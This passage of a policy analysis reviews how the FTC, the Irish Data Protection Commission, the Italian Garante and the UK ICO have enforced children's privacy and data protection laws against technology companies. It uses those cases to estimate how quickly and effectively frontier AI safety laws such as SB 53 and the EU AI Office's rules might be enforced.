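Companies have also had to comply with a stricter COPPA rule since 22 April 2026. They now need separate parental consent to disclose a child's data to third parties, unless the disclosure is "integral" to the service. The FTC has said that training AI is not integral. Companies must also have a written security programme. They may no longer keep children's data indefinitely, and they must publish a policy on how long they keep it. The FTC began the review that led to these changes in 2019, about seven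 years before companies had to comply.

FTC officials have promised vigorous enforcement of the new duties, and Commissioner Mark Meador said the agency was "willing and eager", according to Davis Polk. But Loeb & Loeb described the FTC's recent children's cases as "somewhat routine". All the cases above also concern conduct from before the new duties took effect.

### Kurbo and the deletion of models

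The most important COPPA settlement for AI developers may be a small one involving Kurbo, a subsidiary of the company formerly called Weight Watchers. Kurbo ran a weight-loss app for children as young as eight, and the FTC alleged that it collected their personal information, including health information, without parental permission. In March 2022 the two companies agreed to pay $1.5 million, delete the data, and destroy any "models or algorithms developed in whole or in part" from it. *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022), by the law firm Wiley, quotes this wording from the order.

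The FTC had imposed a similar requirement on a photo app, Everalbum, in 2021, but had never used it in a COPPA case. The reasoning is that a company still profits from the violation if it deletes unlawful data but keeps a model trained on them. Student Privacy Compass' *FTC Requires Algorithmic Disgorgement as a COPPA Remedy for First Time* called its use against Kurbo a sign that the FTC wanted to do more to hold companies accountable. Kurbo executive Michael Colosi replied that the company had never sold children's data or targeted advertising at them (NutritionInsight's *Weight watching for children?* (2022)).

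Losing a model could cost a frontier developer far more than any penalty in SB 53. Deletion is also a drastic remedy, since the order applied to models built even partly from the children's data, and a general-purpose model draws on a huge range of sources. A court might hesitate to order a model with millions of users destroyed over a small part of its training data.

The bigger difficulty for safety commitments is that the remedy depends on how the company obtained its data. Skipping a promised test for biological risks does not mean a developer obtained its training data unlawfully. An authority could argue for an order withdrawing the model until the developer runs the test, but Kurbo would be a weak precedent for destroying the model.

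### Certifiers paid by the companies they certify

Congress expected industry to do some of the enforcement. Under COPPA's "safe harbour" provision, the FTC can approve a private programme whose guidelines protect children at least as well as the COPPA rule does. Companies that follow the guidelines count as complying with COPPA, and answer to the programme's disciplinary process before they face the FTC. By 2019 the FTC had approved seven programmes, which had to review every member at least once a year.

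Reyes and colleagues found 237 apps that these programmes had certified, and they behaved much like the others. About 66% sent persistent identifiers. A third used components whose terms banned their use in children's apps, compared with 19% of the full sample. Most programmes did not publish lists of members, so the researchers had to find certified apps through web searches, and their sample may not be typical. Still, the results give no sign that certification made apps safer.

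Campbell blamed the programmes' incentives. They depend on fees from their members or money from the industry, and a company that dislikes a strict certifier can move to another. The head of the Children's Advertising Review Unit, one of the programmes, said it had stopped publishing its list of members because competitors "poached them". When Campbell's clients requested the programmes' annual reports under freedom of information law, the FTC redacted almost everything that would have shown whether the programmes worked. A review by the office of FTC commissioner Rohit Chopra found that many programmes received very few complaints, often none, and that few of them disciplined or suspended members.

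The lack of complaints proves little, because parents may not notice a seal, and those who do gain nothing by complaining. The programmes have had some effect. The Children's Advertising Review Unit found that Buddy AI, an AI app for young children, had collected personal information without parental consent, and the company then changed its practices (*A Privacy by Design Framework for Large Language Model-Based Applications for Children* (2026)). One programme withdrew in 2021 after FTC staff said they planned to recommend revoking its approval, and the FTC's amended rule requires programmes to send it lists of the companies they have approved.

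Illinois will face the same conflict of interest if frontier developers choose and pay their own auditors. Unlike COPPA certification, passing an audit does not protect a developer from enforcement by the attorney general. Competition between auditors could still favour lenient ones, and an outsider reading a redacted report may not be able to tell whether the auditor was lenient.

### Too little enforcement, or enough to deter?

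The simplest explanation of this record, and the one Egelman gives, is that the FTC has never had enough staff to enforce COPPA. Despite evidence of thousands of violations, the FTC and the state attorneys general bring only a few cases a year, and app developers do not see them as a credible threat. In the research Egelman describes, developers worried much more about being expelled from an app store.

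Alternatively, the FTC may have used its small staff sensibly. It cannot sue thousands of app developers, but it can choose well-known companies in different industries and rely on lawyers to warn other companies. An order against a platform can also reach far more people than an order against an app. The YouTube settlement, for example, affected every channel that made videos for children. The 2018 app study came before all the largest penalties, so it cannot refute this view of recent enforcement.

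Penalties seem more likely to deter large companies than small ones, because large companies employ lawyers who follow FTC cases and have more reason to fear the publicity. But Disney still ended up in court, despite having such lawyers, six years of notice from the YouTube settlement and a specific warning from YouTube. A penalty also cannot deter a developer who does not know what a third-party component is collecting. Even a direct warning may have limited effect. The FTC warned BabyBus, a maker of children's games, in 2014 that it might be collecting location data, yet Reyes and colleagues later found 37 of its apps sending details of users' phones and networks to a Chinese analytics company.

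The record for large companies is more relevant to frontier AI developers, and it shows that penalties can become substantial but may take a long time to get there. COPPA had been in force for 19 years before any company paid more than $5.7 million. Outside evidence will also be harder to find. Academics could test thousands of apps with eight phones and some software, but outsiders can't check in the same way whether an AI developer ran the safety tests it promised.

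Some COPPA duties have also been enforced more than others. Most of the cases allege that a company collected children's data without telling parents or getting their consent, which an investigator can often check by using the service. The VTech case, which included security failures, followed a widely reported breach. By contrast, Campbell called the FTC "exceptionally lax" about the requirement that privacy notices be clear and complete. Campbell's complaints covered the notice for Messenger Kids, in which Facebook told parents that it might transfer children's information to third parties to "support" its business, without fully listing them.

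## What happens when a company breaks an order it has already accepted?

Google, Facebook and Twitter each settled an FTC privacy case in 2011 or 2012 by accepting a twenty-year order. They paid nothing, because the agency can rarely penalise a company for a first deception. All three later paid penalties for allegedly breaking their orders, and Facebook's was $5 billion. TikTok's predecessor accepted an order in a children's privacy case in 2019, and TikTok agreed in 2026 to pay up to $400 million over later conduct.

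The first three orders were administrative, meaning the FTC's commissioners issued them. If a company breaks one, the government can sue for a civil penalty of up to $53,088 per violation, as of 2025. For a company with millions of users, the theoretical maximum total is so large that in practice the two sides negotiate the figure. A court issued the TikTok order, so a breach could also put the company in contempt of court.

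| Company | First order | Alleged breach began | Later payment | Time from breach to payment | Share of a year's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | October 2011 | Late 2011 | $22.5 million, August 2012 | Under 1 year | 0.06% |
| Facebook | August 2012 | December 2012 | $5 billion, July 2019 | 6½ years | 9% |
| Twitter | March 2011 | May 2013 | $150 million, May 2022 | 9 years | 3% |
| TikTok | March 2019 | 2019 | $300 million, August 2026, plus $100 million if a court ends the order | About 7 years | 0.9% to 1.2% |

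Payment dates are the dates the government announced each settlement. The TikTok percentages are based on an annual revenue figure of $33 billion from Fairplay, a group that campaigns against marketing to children. Fairplay did not say exactly which parts of the business the figure covers.

### Google, Facebook and Twitter

The FTC's first case against Google concerned Buzz, a social network that Google added to Gmail in February 2010. The FTC alleged that Google had used Gmail customers' information for a new purpose without permission. The resulting order banned Google from misrepresenting its privacy practices. Within months, Jonathan Mayer, a researcher at Stanford, found that Google was placing advertising cookies in Apple's Safari browser, which blocked most such cookies by default. Google had told Safari users on a help page that this default setting would prevent it from tracking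 them. The *Wall Street Journal* published the findings in February 2012. Google denied that it had broken the order but settled six months later for an amount equal to about five hours of its revenue.

That case was unusually easy to prove because an outsider could see the cookies being set and compare them with a sentence on a public web page.

The FTC's first case against Facebook was partly about a change in December 2009 that made public some information users had marked as private. The 2012 order banned Facebook from misrepresenting how much control users had over their information. The government later alleged in a complaint that, four months after the order, Facebook removed a notice warning users that their friends' apps could collect their data, but kept sharing the data. One such app gathered information on up to 87 million people, which its developer passed to Cambridge Analytica,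 a political consultancy. The *Guardian* reported on the consultancy's use of Facebook data in December 2015, but the FTC did not announce an investigation until March 2018, after a second round of press reports caused an international scandal.

The Justice Department sued in 2019, seven years after the first order, and Facebook settled at once. The company accepted a second administrative order and gave up its right to challenge that order (D.C. Circuit, 2024). Facebook had to create a privacy committee of independent directors, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had to certify compliance personally every quarter. He could face civil and criminal penalties for a false certification.

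In May 2023 the FTC said that Facebook, by then called Meta, had broken this order too. Some of the alleged violations involved faults in a children's messaging app. This time the FTC tried to rewrite the order rather than sue for another penalty. According to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Rejects Meta's Bid To Halt FTC Hearing Over Teens' Data*, it proposed to ban Meta from using minors' data for advertising or algorithms. It also proposed to ban Meta from launching new products until an outside assessor confirmed that its privacy programme worked.

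Meta argued that only a federal court could change the settlement. The trial judge ruled that he had no jurisdiction over the agreement, and in March 2024 the appeals court refused to halt the FTC's proceeding while Meta pursued a separate constitutional challenge. In January 2025 the commissioners ruled that they had the power to modify consent orders (FTC, *Commission Decision Regarding Section 5(b) Modification Authority*). Four months later the appeals court revived Meta's argument and sent it back to the trial judge (Bloomberg Law, *Court Revives Facebook Challenge to FTC Settlement Revision*, 2025). The government was still opposing Meta's renewed motion in April 2026 (MLex, *US asks court to reject Meta's renewed attempt*, 2026). By then the two sides had spent almost three years arguing over who could change the order, and none of the proposed restrictions applied to Meta. A separate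 case against Meta, under COPPA and state laws, had gone to trial in Oakland by August 2026 (Ortutay, *TikTok settles children's privacy suit with DOJ for $400 million*, 2026).

Twitter's first order followed two break-ins in 2009, when hackers gained administrative control of the service and sent messages from other people's accounts. The order prohibited Twitter from misleading users about privacy and security. The government later alleged that from May 2013 to September 2019, Twitter asked users for phone numbers and email addresses to secure their accounts, then let advertisers use that information for targeting. More than 140 million people supplied it. The misuse was hard to see from outside the company and became public only when Twitter disclosed it in October 2019. Twitter settled for $150 million two years and seven months later.

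### TikTok

Musical.ly was an app for short videos set to music, and many of its users were young children. According to PPC Land (2026), until October 2016 the app had a tab that listed other users within 50 miles, and anyone could message them. It did not ask new users their age until July 2017. The Chinese company ByteDance bought Musical.ly in December 2017 and merged it into TikTok in 2018.

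In February 2019 the government sued Musical.ly for violating COPPA and filed an agreed settlement with the complaint. The company paid $5.7 million. A court order in March permanently banned the company and its successors from violating COPPA and required it to delete data from under-age accounts. It also had to keep compliance records until 2029, and the government could demand further reports under penalty of perjury (Rijo, 2026, *DOJ's $100m bid to lift TikTok child privacy order faces rejection*). Unlike the other three companies' orders, this one did not require regular outside assessments.

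Fairplay and other advocacy groups complained to the FTC in May 2020 that TikTok was ignoring the order. The government sued in August 2024. Its complaint alleged that TikTok had knowingly let children open ordinary accounts since 2019 and had often failed to delete accounts when parents asked. TikTok also allegedly collected email addresses unlawfully even in "Kids Mode", a restricted version for children under 13. An official called TikTok and its parent company, ByteDance, "repeat offenders" (Department of Justice's *Justice Department Sues TikTok and Parent Company ByteDance for Widespread Violations*). The complaint also alleged that staff reviewing suspected children's accounts spent an average of five to seven seconds on each.

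The two sides settled on 21 August 2026, before any court had ruled on these allegations and without TikTok admitting wrongdoing. TikTok agreed to pay $300 million immediately and another $100 million if a court cancelled the 2019 order. The Justice Department announced no new duties for the company and said TikTok had already made extensive improvements.

The government asked the court to cancel the order the same day. According to PPC Land, its motion relied mainly on TikTok's change of ownership. A US joint venture, in which ByteDance kept only a 19.9% stake, had run the American service since January 2026. The government called this venture a successor to Musical.ly "thrice removed", and argued that it should not have to follow rules written for a foreign-owned company's old conduct. A TikTok employee also said in a sworn declaration that all new users had to give a date of birth and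 that hundreds of staff worked on finding under-age accounts, but did not say how many children remained on the service. COPPA would still apply without the order, but the government would lose its right to demand records and interview employees, and would have to bring a new lawsuit over any new violation.

TikTok would pay the last $100 million only if the judge ended the order, so the government had a financial interest in ending its own oversight. The motion mentioned a "substantial payment" but did not give the amount or explain the condition. ComplexDiscovery's *DOJ ties a quarter of TikTok’s $400 million* cautions that the public documents do not show how much the parties thought each part of the deal was worth. Still, TikTok was willing to pay about seventeen times Musical.ly's original penalty to end an order with two and a half years of record-keeping left, which suggests that supervision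 was a burden. But the order's ban on violating COPPA had no end date, so TikTok may have cared more about escaping the risk of contempt than about the paperwork.

Judge George Wu tentatively refused the request on 18 September. The government had proposed a lenient test, under which a court should grant an unopposed request unless the result would be unfair, inadequate or unreasonable. As a fallback, it argued that it also met the stricter test for contested cases. Wu used the language of the stricter test in his reasons. He wrote that, without more detail, the court could not determine that the settlement was "a durable remedy" or that ending the order was "suitably tailored" to the change in circumstances (Shepardson (2026), in *US judge signals rejection of part of TikTok privacy settlement*). Neither side had shown that the order's duties were no longer needed.

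At a hearing three days later, Wu said that the Justice Department's request was not enough by itself and that the department had given no information about why the order should end, according to Law360's *'So What?': Judge Pans DOJ Bid To End TikTok Consent Decree*. The motion asked only to end the 2019 order, and the $300 million did not depend on it, although MediaPost's *Judge Rejects FTC-TikTok Settlement Over Children's Privacy* (2026) reported a rejection of the entire settlement. The tentative ruling was "without prejudice", so the government can try again with better evidence. Until a court agrees to end the order, it remains in force and TikTok does not owe the last $100 million.

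### Outside assessments

Google and Facebook each had to obtain an outside assessment of their privacy programmes after six months and then every two years. Each company chose and paid its own assessor, subject to an FTC official's approval. The assessor described the company's privacy controls, explained why they suited its size and business, and certified whether they worked well enough to give "reasonable assurance" of privacy. Only the first report went to the FTC automatically. The company kept the later ones and handed them over on request.

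Both companies hired the accounting firm PwC. Its first report on Google covered the six months to April 2012 and found the company's controls effective, although Google was bypassing Safari's settings for part of that time. PwC reached the same conclusion about Facebook for the two years to February 2017. Facebook had known since December 2015 that an app developer had passed users' data to Cambridge Analytica.

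PwC could have followed its instructions and still missed both problems. Megan Gray, a privacy lawyer who studied these reports in 2018, pointed out that they were not audits in the ordinary sense. In many of them, the company's managers stated which controls they had and that these worked, and the assessor tested those statements. A company can have a working procedure for reviewing new products and still have a false sentence on its help page, and an assessor who looks only at the procedure will pass the company.

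Facebook's second order was meant to correct this by requiring the assessor to gather and test evidence independently, rather than rely mainly on what managers said. The new assessor found gaps in the privacy programme, and the FTC cited them when it proposed further restrictions in 2023. This is only one company, but it suggests that an assessor can be useful even when the company pays, provided the order specifies what to test. The frontier AI audits that Illinois will require from 2028 could fail as PwC's early assessments did if auditors confirm that a developer has a testing procedure but never check the published results against the test records.

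Stricter assessment also creates new disputes. In 2023, X, formerly Twitter, asked a court to end or change its order, alleging that the FTC had improperly pressured its assessor, Ernst & Young, to find fault. The judge refused. The FTC needs to question assessors closely for their reports to be useful, but a company can describe this as interference.

### Were the second penalties enough?

Critics say large companies can treat these penalties as a business expense. Facebook's share price rose on the day newspapers first reported the $5 billion figure for its settlement. The FTC approved that settlement by three to two. The dissenting commissioners, Rohit Chopra and Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, objected that it left Facebook's advertising business largely unchanged and released its executives from liability for past violations of the order. Slaughter would have sued both the company and Zuckerberg.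 Haley Hinkle, Fairplay's policy counsel, made a similar criticism of the TikTok deal, calling the money "a drop in the bucket" and noting that the agreement added no new duties.

Peiter Zatko, a former head of security at Twitter, told the Senate in September 2022 that the company worried little about one-off fines and feared some foreign regulators more than the FTC. Zatko said the FTC in practice let companies assess their own compliance. Twitter had dismissed Zatko that January and disputed many of the allegations. But the testimony is consistent with the company's record, since the alleged misuse of phone numbers continued for more than six years while Twitter was under an order.

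The FTC majority defended the Facebook settlement mainly by arguing that a trial would have taken years and probably produced less. Facebook's penalty was a far larger share of its revenue than the other companies' penalties were of theirs, and Facebook accepted duties that a judge might not have imposed. Quarterly certification gives a chief executive a personal reason to ask whether the company is complying. It holds the executive less accountable than being named in the lawsuit would, because it covers only future conduct and the government would have to prove that a certification was false. No public case has tested it against Zuckerberg.

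The evidence that these penalties deter other companies is mixed. Google's penalty was probably too small to deter anyone, and nine months after it, Twitter began using security phone numbers for advertising. The July 2019 complaint against Facebook alleged the same practice, and Twitter stopped it that September. Twitter called its use inadvertent and did not link the two events, but the timing makes it plausible that a $5 billion case led its staff to check. If the government's allegations against TikTok are true, Facebook's settlement had less effect there, since the allegations cover the five years after the settlement as well as the months before it.

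The structural duties are the best part of the defence, but the TikTok settlement has none. The government accepted money, added no assessor or certification, and tried to remove the existing supervision. The judge refused to remove it, but he could only rule on the request before him, so he could not add the missing duties.

### How long could an AI developer wait?

Like Google, Facebook and Twitter, an AI developer that deceived the public about safety for the first time would receive an order and probably no penalty. The wait for a substantial penalty therefore covers both the first case and the second. It lasted two and a half years for Google, from the launch of Buzz to the Safari penalty. It lasted more than nine and a half years for Facebook, counting from its December 2009 change, about twelve for TikTok, from Musical.ly's launch, and more than thirteen for Twitter, from the first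 break-in. If enforcement took as long as in the three slower cases, a developer that first misled the public in January 2027 would pay a substantial penalty between 2036 and 2040.

That range assumes the developer breaks its order and the government acts. Most companies under FTC orders never face a public second case, and outsiders usually cannot tell whether they complied or broke the order without being caught.

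Much of the delay comes before anyone outside the company has good evidence. Google settled six months after the press reported its conduct, Facebook sixteen months after the 2018 scandal, and Twitter two years and seven months after its own disclosure. TikTok is the exception, because it settled more than six years after advocacy groups complained in 2020. A false claim about an AI safety test would resemble Twitter's case more than Google's, since the test records are inside the company. A whistleblower or a mandatory incident report could shorten the wait by years.

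California can seek a penalty under SB 53 without first obtaining an order. If the attorney general has clear public evidence and treats the case as a priority, one to three years is a reasonable estimate for a first sanction. But SB 53's maximum penalty stays the same for repeat offenders, and New York's only triples. Unless a court counts a great many violations, neither law would produce an increase close to Facebook's under federal law, which went from no penalty to $5 billion.

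## What have European data protection authorities enforced?

European regulators can fine a company for its first violation, whereas the FTC usually has to wait for a second. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, took effect on 25 May 2018 and allows fines for serious violations of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Every member state has a data protection authority to enforce it. If weak powers and small staffs explain the patchy American record, European enforcement should have been better.

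Judging by the number of cases, European data protection authorities have enforced the GDPR. CMS's *Enforcement Tracker Report 2026* (2026), a law firm's survey of known GDPR fines, gives a total of about €6.11 billion since 2018 and an average of €2.28 million, which implies roughly 2,700 fines. But Irish fines, mostly against large technology companies, make up about two thirds of the total, and those companies have paid almost none of that money.

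### Why the biggest cases go to Ireland

A company that operates across the EU answers mainly to the authority in the country where it has its main European establishment. For Meta, Google, Microsoft, TikTok and X, that country is Ireland, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) is their lead authority.

The DPC investigates and sends a draft decision to the authorities of the other countries affected. Any of them can lodge a "relevant and reasoned objection". If the DPC does not amend its draft to meet the objection, the dispute goes to the European Data Protection Board, where all the national authorities sit, and the board's ruling is binding. The procedure stops a company from relying only on a lenient regulator of its choice, but it adds a stage at which the regulators can disagree.

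European data protection authorities sometimes take their disagreements to court. In December 2022 the European Data Protection Board told Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) to investigate how Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp used especially sensitive data. The DPC sued, arguing that the board could not order new investigations, and lost in January 2025.

The Data Protection Commission (DPC) had 295 staff at the end of 2025 and a budget of €29.12 million, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). New cases rose by 45% to 16,160, while funding rose by about €1 million. The DPC finished four large-scale inquiries, three of them into Irish public bodies. The fourth concerned TikTok and accounted for €530 million of the year's €530.8 million in fines.

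Two campaign groups have published the best-known criticisms of this system. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties calculated in 2023 that the board had overruled three quarters of Ireland's decisions in EU-wide cases and demanded tougher action. The Austrian group noyb calculated in January 2025 that only 1.3% of cases before European authorities end in a fine.

The noyb figure is the weaker evidence, because most complaints are minor. In Ireland, 42% of the GDPR complaints in 2025 were about people's requests for copies of their own data, and the DPC found that most of these arose from a separate problem, such as a falling-out with an employer. The DPC argues that an amicable settlement is often the best result for the complainant, and 163 of the 208 cross-border complaints it concluded that year were settled amicably.

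The Irish Council's figure is harder to rebut, since it compares the DPC with other regulators looking at the same facts. For example, the DPC had proposed fining WhatsApp no more than €50 million, but fined it €225 million after the board's ruling. It had proposed no fine in the case that led to the largest GDPR penalty so far, €1.2 billion against Meta.

### How long the large cases took

| Case | Complaint or inquiry began | Decision | Fine | Latest position |
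|---|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp: telling users how it shared their data | December 2018 | August 2021 | €225 million | Sent back to a lower EU court, February 2026 |
| Instagram: children's accounts | 2020 | September 2022 | €405 million | Under appeal, April 2026 |
| Meta: transfers to the United States | 2020 | May 2023 | €1.2 billion | Under appeal, April 2026 |
| TikTok: children's accounts | September 2021 | September 2023 | €345 million | Under appeal, April 2026 |
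| LinkedIn: targeted advertising | 2018 | October 2024 | €310 million | Preliminary questions before the Supreme Court, October 2026 |
| TikTok: transfers to China | September 2021 | April 2025 | €530 million | Violations upheld, orders sent back, June 2026 |
| Google: location data | 2018 | September 2026 | €403 million | Challenged, November 2026 |

The two children's cases were among the quickest, taking about two years each. Instagram had let teenagers open business accounts that displayed their phone numbers or email addresses, and TikTok had made children's accounts public by default. Both cases protected users up to age 17, whereas COPPA covers children only up to age 12.

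Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) has acted alone since the country left the EU. It fined TikTok £12.7 million in 2023, after estimating that more than a million children under 13 had used the app in 2020 against TikTok's own rules. TikTok appealed, but dropped the appeal and agreed to pay in September 2026, according to The News International's *TikTok drops appeal, agrees to pay £12.7m child data fine* (2026). The agreement came a month after TikTok's much larger settlement with the US government.

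Google's location case took about eight years from the first complaints. By then the company had made several changes to how it handled users' data (The Irish Times, *Google fine of more than €400m a win for data protection watchdogs*, 2026). Another complaint from 2018, about Meta's refusal to give a user some of the data it held, had produced only a draft decision by October 2025. The draft could lead to a fine of up to €430 million. Meta challenged it in court and lost in May 2026 (The Irish Times, *Meta loses High Court challenge to possible €430m fine*, 2026).

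Purely Irish cases have been just as slow as cross-border ones, although critics often blame the lead-authority system for these delays. In October 2019 the DPC opened an inquiry into a ransomware attack on a hospital laboratory. It finished its reports in March 2021 and sent out a draft decision in December 2025, and no other country's regulator had a say in the case. The delays must therefore come partly from the DPC itself, and reforming the cross-border procedure would not fix that part.

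Regulators can avoid the system if another law allows it. In September 2025 the French authority fined Google €325 million over cookies and advertisements placed among users' emails. The European Data Protection Board's *Cookies and advertisements inserted between emails* (2025) lists this as a national case because France relied on its own cookie and marketing rules.

### The 72-hour deadline

The GDPR duty most similar to AI incident reporting is the requirement to notify the regulator of a data breach within 72 hours. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) received 6,521 notifications in 2025, half of them about letters or emails sent to the wrong person. It has fined organisations that reported late, including Twitter, which paid €450,000 in a 2020 case. The University of Limerick filed three of its twelve notifications late, and an education board in Dublin took more than two years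 to warn people whose data were at risk, although the DPC had asked it to.

The penalties were small and slow. Limerick was fined €98,000, for poor security as well as late reporting, almost six years after the last of the breaches. The DPC could easily prove lateness because the university had eventually reported, which left two dates to compare, but an organisation that never reports is much harder to catch.

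The volume of trivial reports may help regulators notice companies that fail to report, since a large company that never files one looks odd. SB 53 covers only a few kinds of very serious incident, so an AI developer that reports nothing will not stand out.

### Why companies have paid so little

A fine from Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) is not payable until a court confirms it. The company has 28 days to appeal, and if it does, the DPC cannot collect anything until the appeal is over. The DPC's *Fines*, an official list last updated in April 2026, lists €4.04 billion in fines, of which the DPC had collected about €20 million, or 0.5%.

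The list records 21 paid fines. Public bodies such as universities, councils and the child protection agency paid more than half of them. Meta paid €17 million, which is 85% of the money collected. Every fine above €17 million was under appeal. Total fines had grown to about €4.5 billion by September, but companies had still paid barely €20 million, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). Companies also contest smaller fines. In November, Tinder challenged an €11 million fine in court (*Tinder challenges €11m DPC fine in High Court*, The Irish Times, 2026).

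The DPC told the broadcaster RTÉ (2026) that most of the cases with uncollected fines were under appeal in the Irish courts. This is a fair defence of the regulator, but the appeals system is still too slow. LinkedIn's appeal has been stuck since 2025 on what kind of appeal the law allows, including whether a company can introduce evidence it never showed the DPC. No Irish court held a trial on that question until seven years after the GDPR took effect. WhatsApp spent nearly five years establishing that it could challenge the European Data Protection Board's part in its fine. In February, the Court of Justice ruled in *WhatsApp Ireland v European Data Protection Board* (2026) that it could, and sent the case back to a lower court to consider the merits for the first time.

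An unpaid fine is still a sanction and can affect a company's accounts, although the delay in payment removes most of the urgency. The Irish Times' *TikTok’s Irish arm cuts headcount by 600 as legal provisions rise* (2026) reported that TikTok's Irish arm has set aside more than €900 million for legal matters. Its two Irish fines total €875 million, but the provision may also cover other disputes.

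Courts also annul some fines. Luxembourg's authority fined Amazon €746 million in 2021 over targeted advertising. In March 2026 a Luxembourg court largely agreed that Amazon had broken the law, but annulled the fine because the authority had not properly assessed fault and proportionality.

### TikTok's transfers to China

A binding order can matter more to a company than a fine. The DPC found that TikTok staff in China could access European users' data remotely, and that TikTok had not shown that the data were as well protected there as in the EU. In April 2025 it gave TikTok six months to comply or stop the transfers to China, and TikTok fought the order.

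TikTok told the High Court that obeying the order would cost billions and require relocating thousands of staff. The DPC replied that the rights of 159 million monthly users were at risk, according to the High Court's *Tiktok Technology Limited & Anor v Data Protection Commission* (2025). The court suspended the order that November, on condition that TikTok told users more about the transfers and pursued its appeal quickly. It considered the risk to users limited and temporary, and the damage to TikTok almost impossible to quantify. RTÉ reported that the Supreme Court later agreed.

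In June 2026, Ireland's High Court rejected most of TikTok's appeal. It upheld the findings that TikTok had broken the law, but cancelled the corrective orders and told the DPC to reconsider them. *The TikTok Decision* (Arthur Cox, 2026), a law firm's briefing, says the court cancelled the orders because of two errors: the DPC had refused to consider an expert opinion on Chinese law, and it had not explained why TikTok's new privacy measures made no difference to the orders. The judge ruled on the fines separately on 30 June. *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok’s China data-transfer ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that TikTok could keep sending data to China while the DPC reconsidered. Almost five years after the inquiry opened, the DPC had established the violations but had changed rather little in practice.

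The case also shows how much a regulator depends on what a company tells it. Throughout the inquiry, TikTok said that it did not store European users' data on servers in China. In April 2025, after the DPC had already sent its draft to the other authorities, TikTok disclosed that it had found some there, and the DPC had to open a second inquiry.

### ChatGPT, Replika and Clearview

The Italian authority, the Garante, acted much faster on ChatGPT. On 20 March 2023, a fault let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later, and four months after the product's launch, the Garante issued an emergency order to stop OpenAI from processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI withdrew the service from Italy. OpenAI restored it about four weeks later, after adding a privacy notice, a way for users to opt out of having their data used for training, and an age check.

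The Garante took far longer to impose a fine. In November 2024 it ordered OpenAI to pay €15 million and run a six-month public information campaign. It had found, among other things, that OpenAI trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis and failed to notify the March 2023 breach properly. A court in Rome suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it in March 2026. The court's reasons, published in May 2026, concerned jurisdiction and did not clear OpenAI of the violations. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) summarises them as a finding that Italy had no right to judge the company. OpenAI had set up an Irish company in February 2024, nine months before the fine, which made the lead-authority system apply.

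By March 2026 no other European authority had issued a final decision about ChatGPT's launch, although several had opened investigations in 2023. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) contrasts this with what regulators achieved informally. After talks with Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) in June 2024, Meta paused its plan to train AI models on Europeans' public posts. It resumed nearly a year later with clearer notices and an easier way to object. In August 2024 the DPC asked the High Court for an urgent order to stop X from training its Grok chatbot on users' posts, and within weeks X agreed to stop permanently.

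The urgent measures produced changes in weeks, while the fine took 19 months to impose and had no lasting effect. But orders don't always work better than fines, since the one against TikTok failed. How hard it was to comply seems to explain much of the difference between the orders' results. OpenAI could get back into a large market by adding a notice and some settings, so it had little reason to fight. TikTok said that compliance would disrupt its whole business, and a court was willing to wait.

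Urgent action also tends to leave matters unresolved. A national measure under the GDPR's urgency procedure can last at most three months. Urgent action also sets little precedent, because companies usually concede before a court rules. The DPC's agreement with X did not settle how Grok could use public posts. In April 2025 the DPC opened a full inquiry into the subject, and at the end of the year it was still gathering information.

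Replika, a companion chatbot made by the American company Luka, is a less encouraging example. In February 2023 the Garante ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data, mainly because of the risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people. The order prompted Luka to introduce age checks, but nobody made sure they were adequate, and the Garante found that they still weren't when it fined the company €5 million in 2025.

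Clearview AI is an American company that built a facial recognition database from photographs on the internet. The Italian, Greek and French authorities each fined it €20 million in 2022. France added €5.2 million in 2023 because Clearview had not complied, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview has no office in the EU, and the privacy group noyb said in October 2025 that the company had ignored the EU fines. A regulator has little power to compel a company with no local assets or customers. Most frontier developers sell heavily in Europe, so this problem should mainly arise with a smaller developer or one that decides to leave the market.

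### The UK children's code

Britain has had some success with a different method. The ICO's children's code, formally the Age Appropriate Design Code, sets 15 standards for online services that children are likely to use. For example, privacy settings should be high and location tracking off by default, and services should not nudge children into giving up more data. Breaking the code is not itself an offence, but the ICO and the courts take the code into account when deciding whether a company has broken data protection law.

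The code came into force in September 2020 and gave companies a year to adapt. Shortly before the year ended, Instagram began making new accounts for younger teenagers private by default, YouTube turned off autoplay for under-18s, and TikTok stopped sending them notifications late at night. The companies made these changes without the ICO having to fine anyone first. Its £12.7 million penalty against TikTok was for conduct from before the code existed.

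It is uncertain how much of this was due to the code. American politicians were pressing the same companies about children at the time, and some of the changes applied worldwide. But the changes came close to the deadline, and the standards, unlike the GDPR's general principles, described particular settings. Engineers could change these with little work, and parents, journalists and officials could check them by opening an account. Few AI safety duties are as easy for outsiders to check.

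### The 2025 reform and the AI Office

In late 2025 the EU adopted a regulation to speed up cross-border privacy cases. It will apply from April 2027. Lead authorities will normally have 15 months to produce a draft decision, with up to 12 more in complicated cases, and every country will use the same rules on which complaints are admissible. Under those limits the DPC would have had to produce its draft decision on TikTok's data transfers by the end of 2023. The reform should help most with the oldest complaints, but it does not address appeals, which are holding up payment of nearly all the money from fines.

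The AI Office should avoid some of these problems, because it is part of the European Commission and supervises general-purpose models across the EU. It has no lead authority to wait for, and a developer could not defeat a fine by opening an office in Dublin, as OpenAI in effect did with its Italian fine. The Office's fines will also be easier to collect, because companies challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's courts, where an appeal does not automatically suspend payment. In competition cases, a company that appeals normally has to pay provisionally or provide a bank guarantee.

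The AI Office will still rely on developers for most of its information, as the DPC relied on TikTok. It will have to justify each measure in detail, since judges in Dublin and Luxembourg struck down measures against companies that had broken the law. It is also less independent than a data protection authority, which the GDPR shields from government instructions. The Office is part of the Commission, which negotiates trade agreements and promotes Europe's AI industry, and either task could make the Commission reluctant to fine an American developer.

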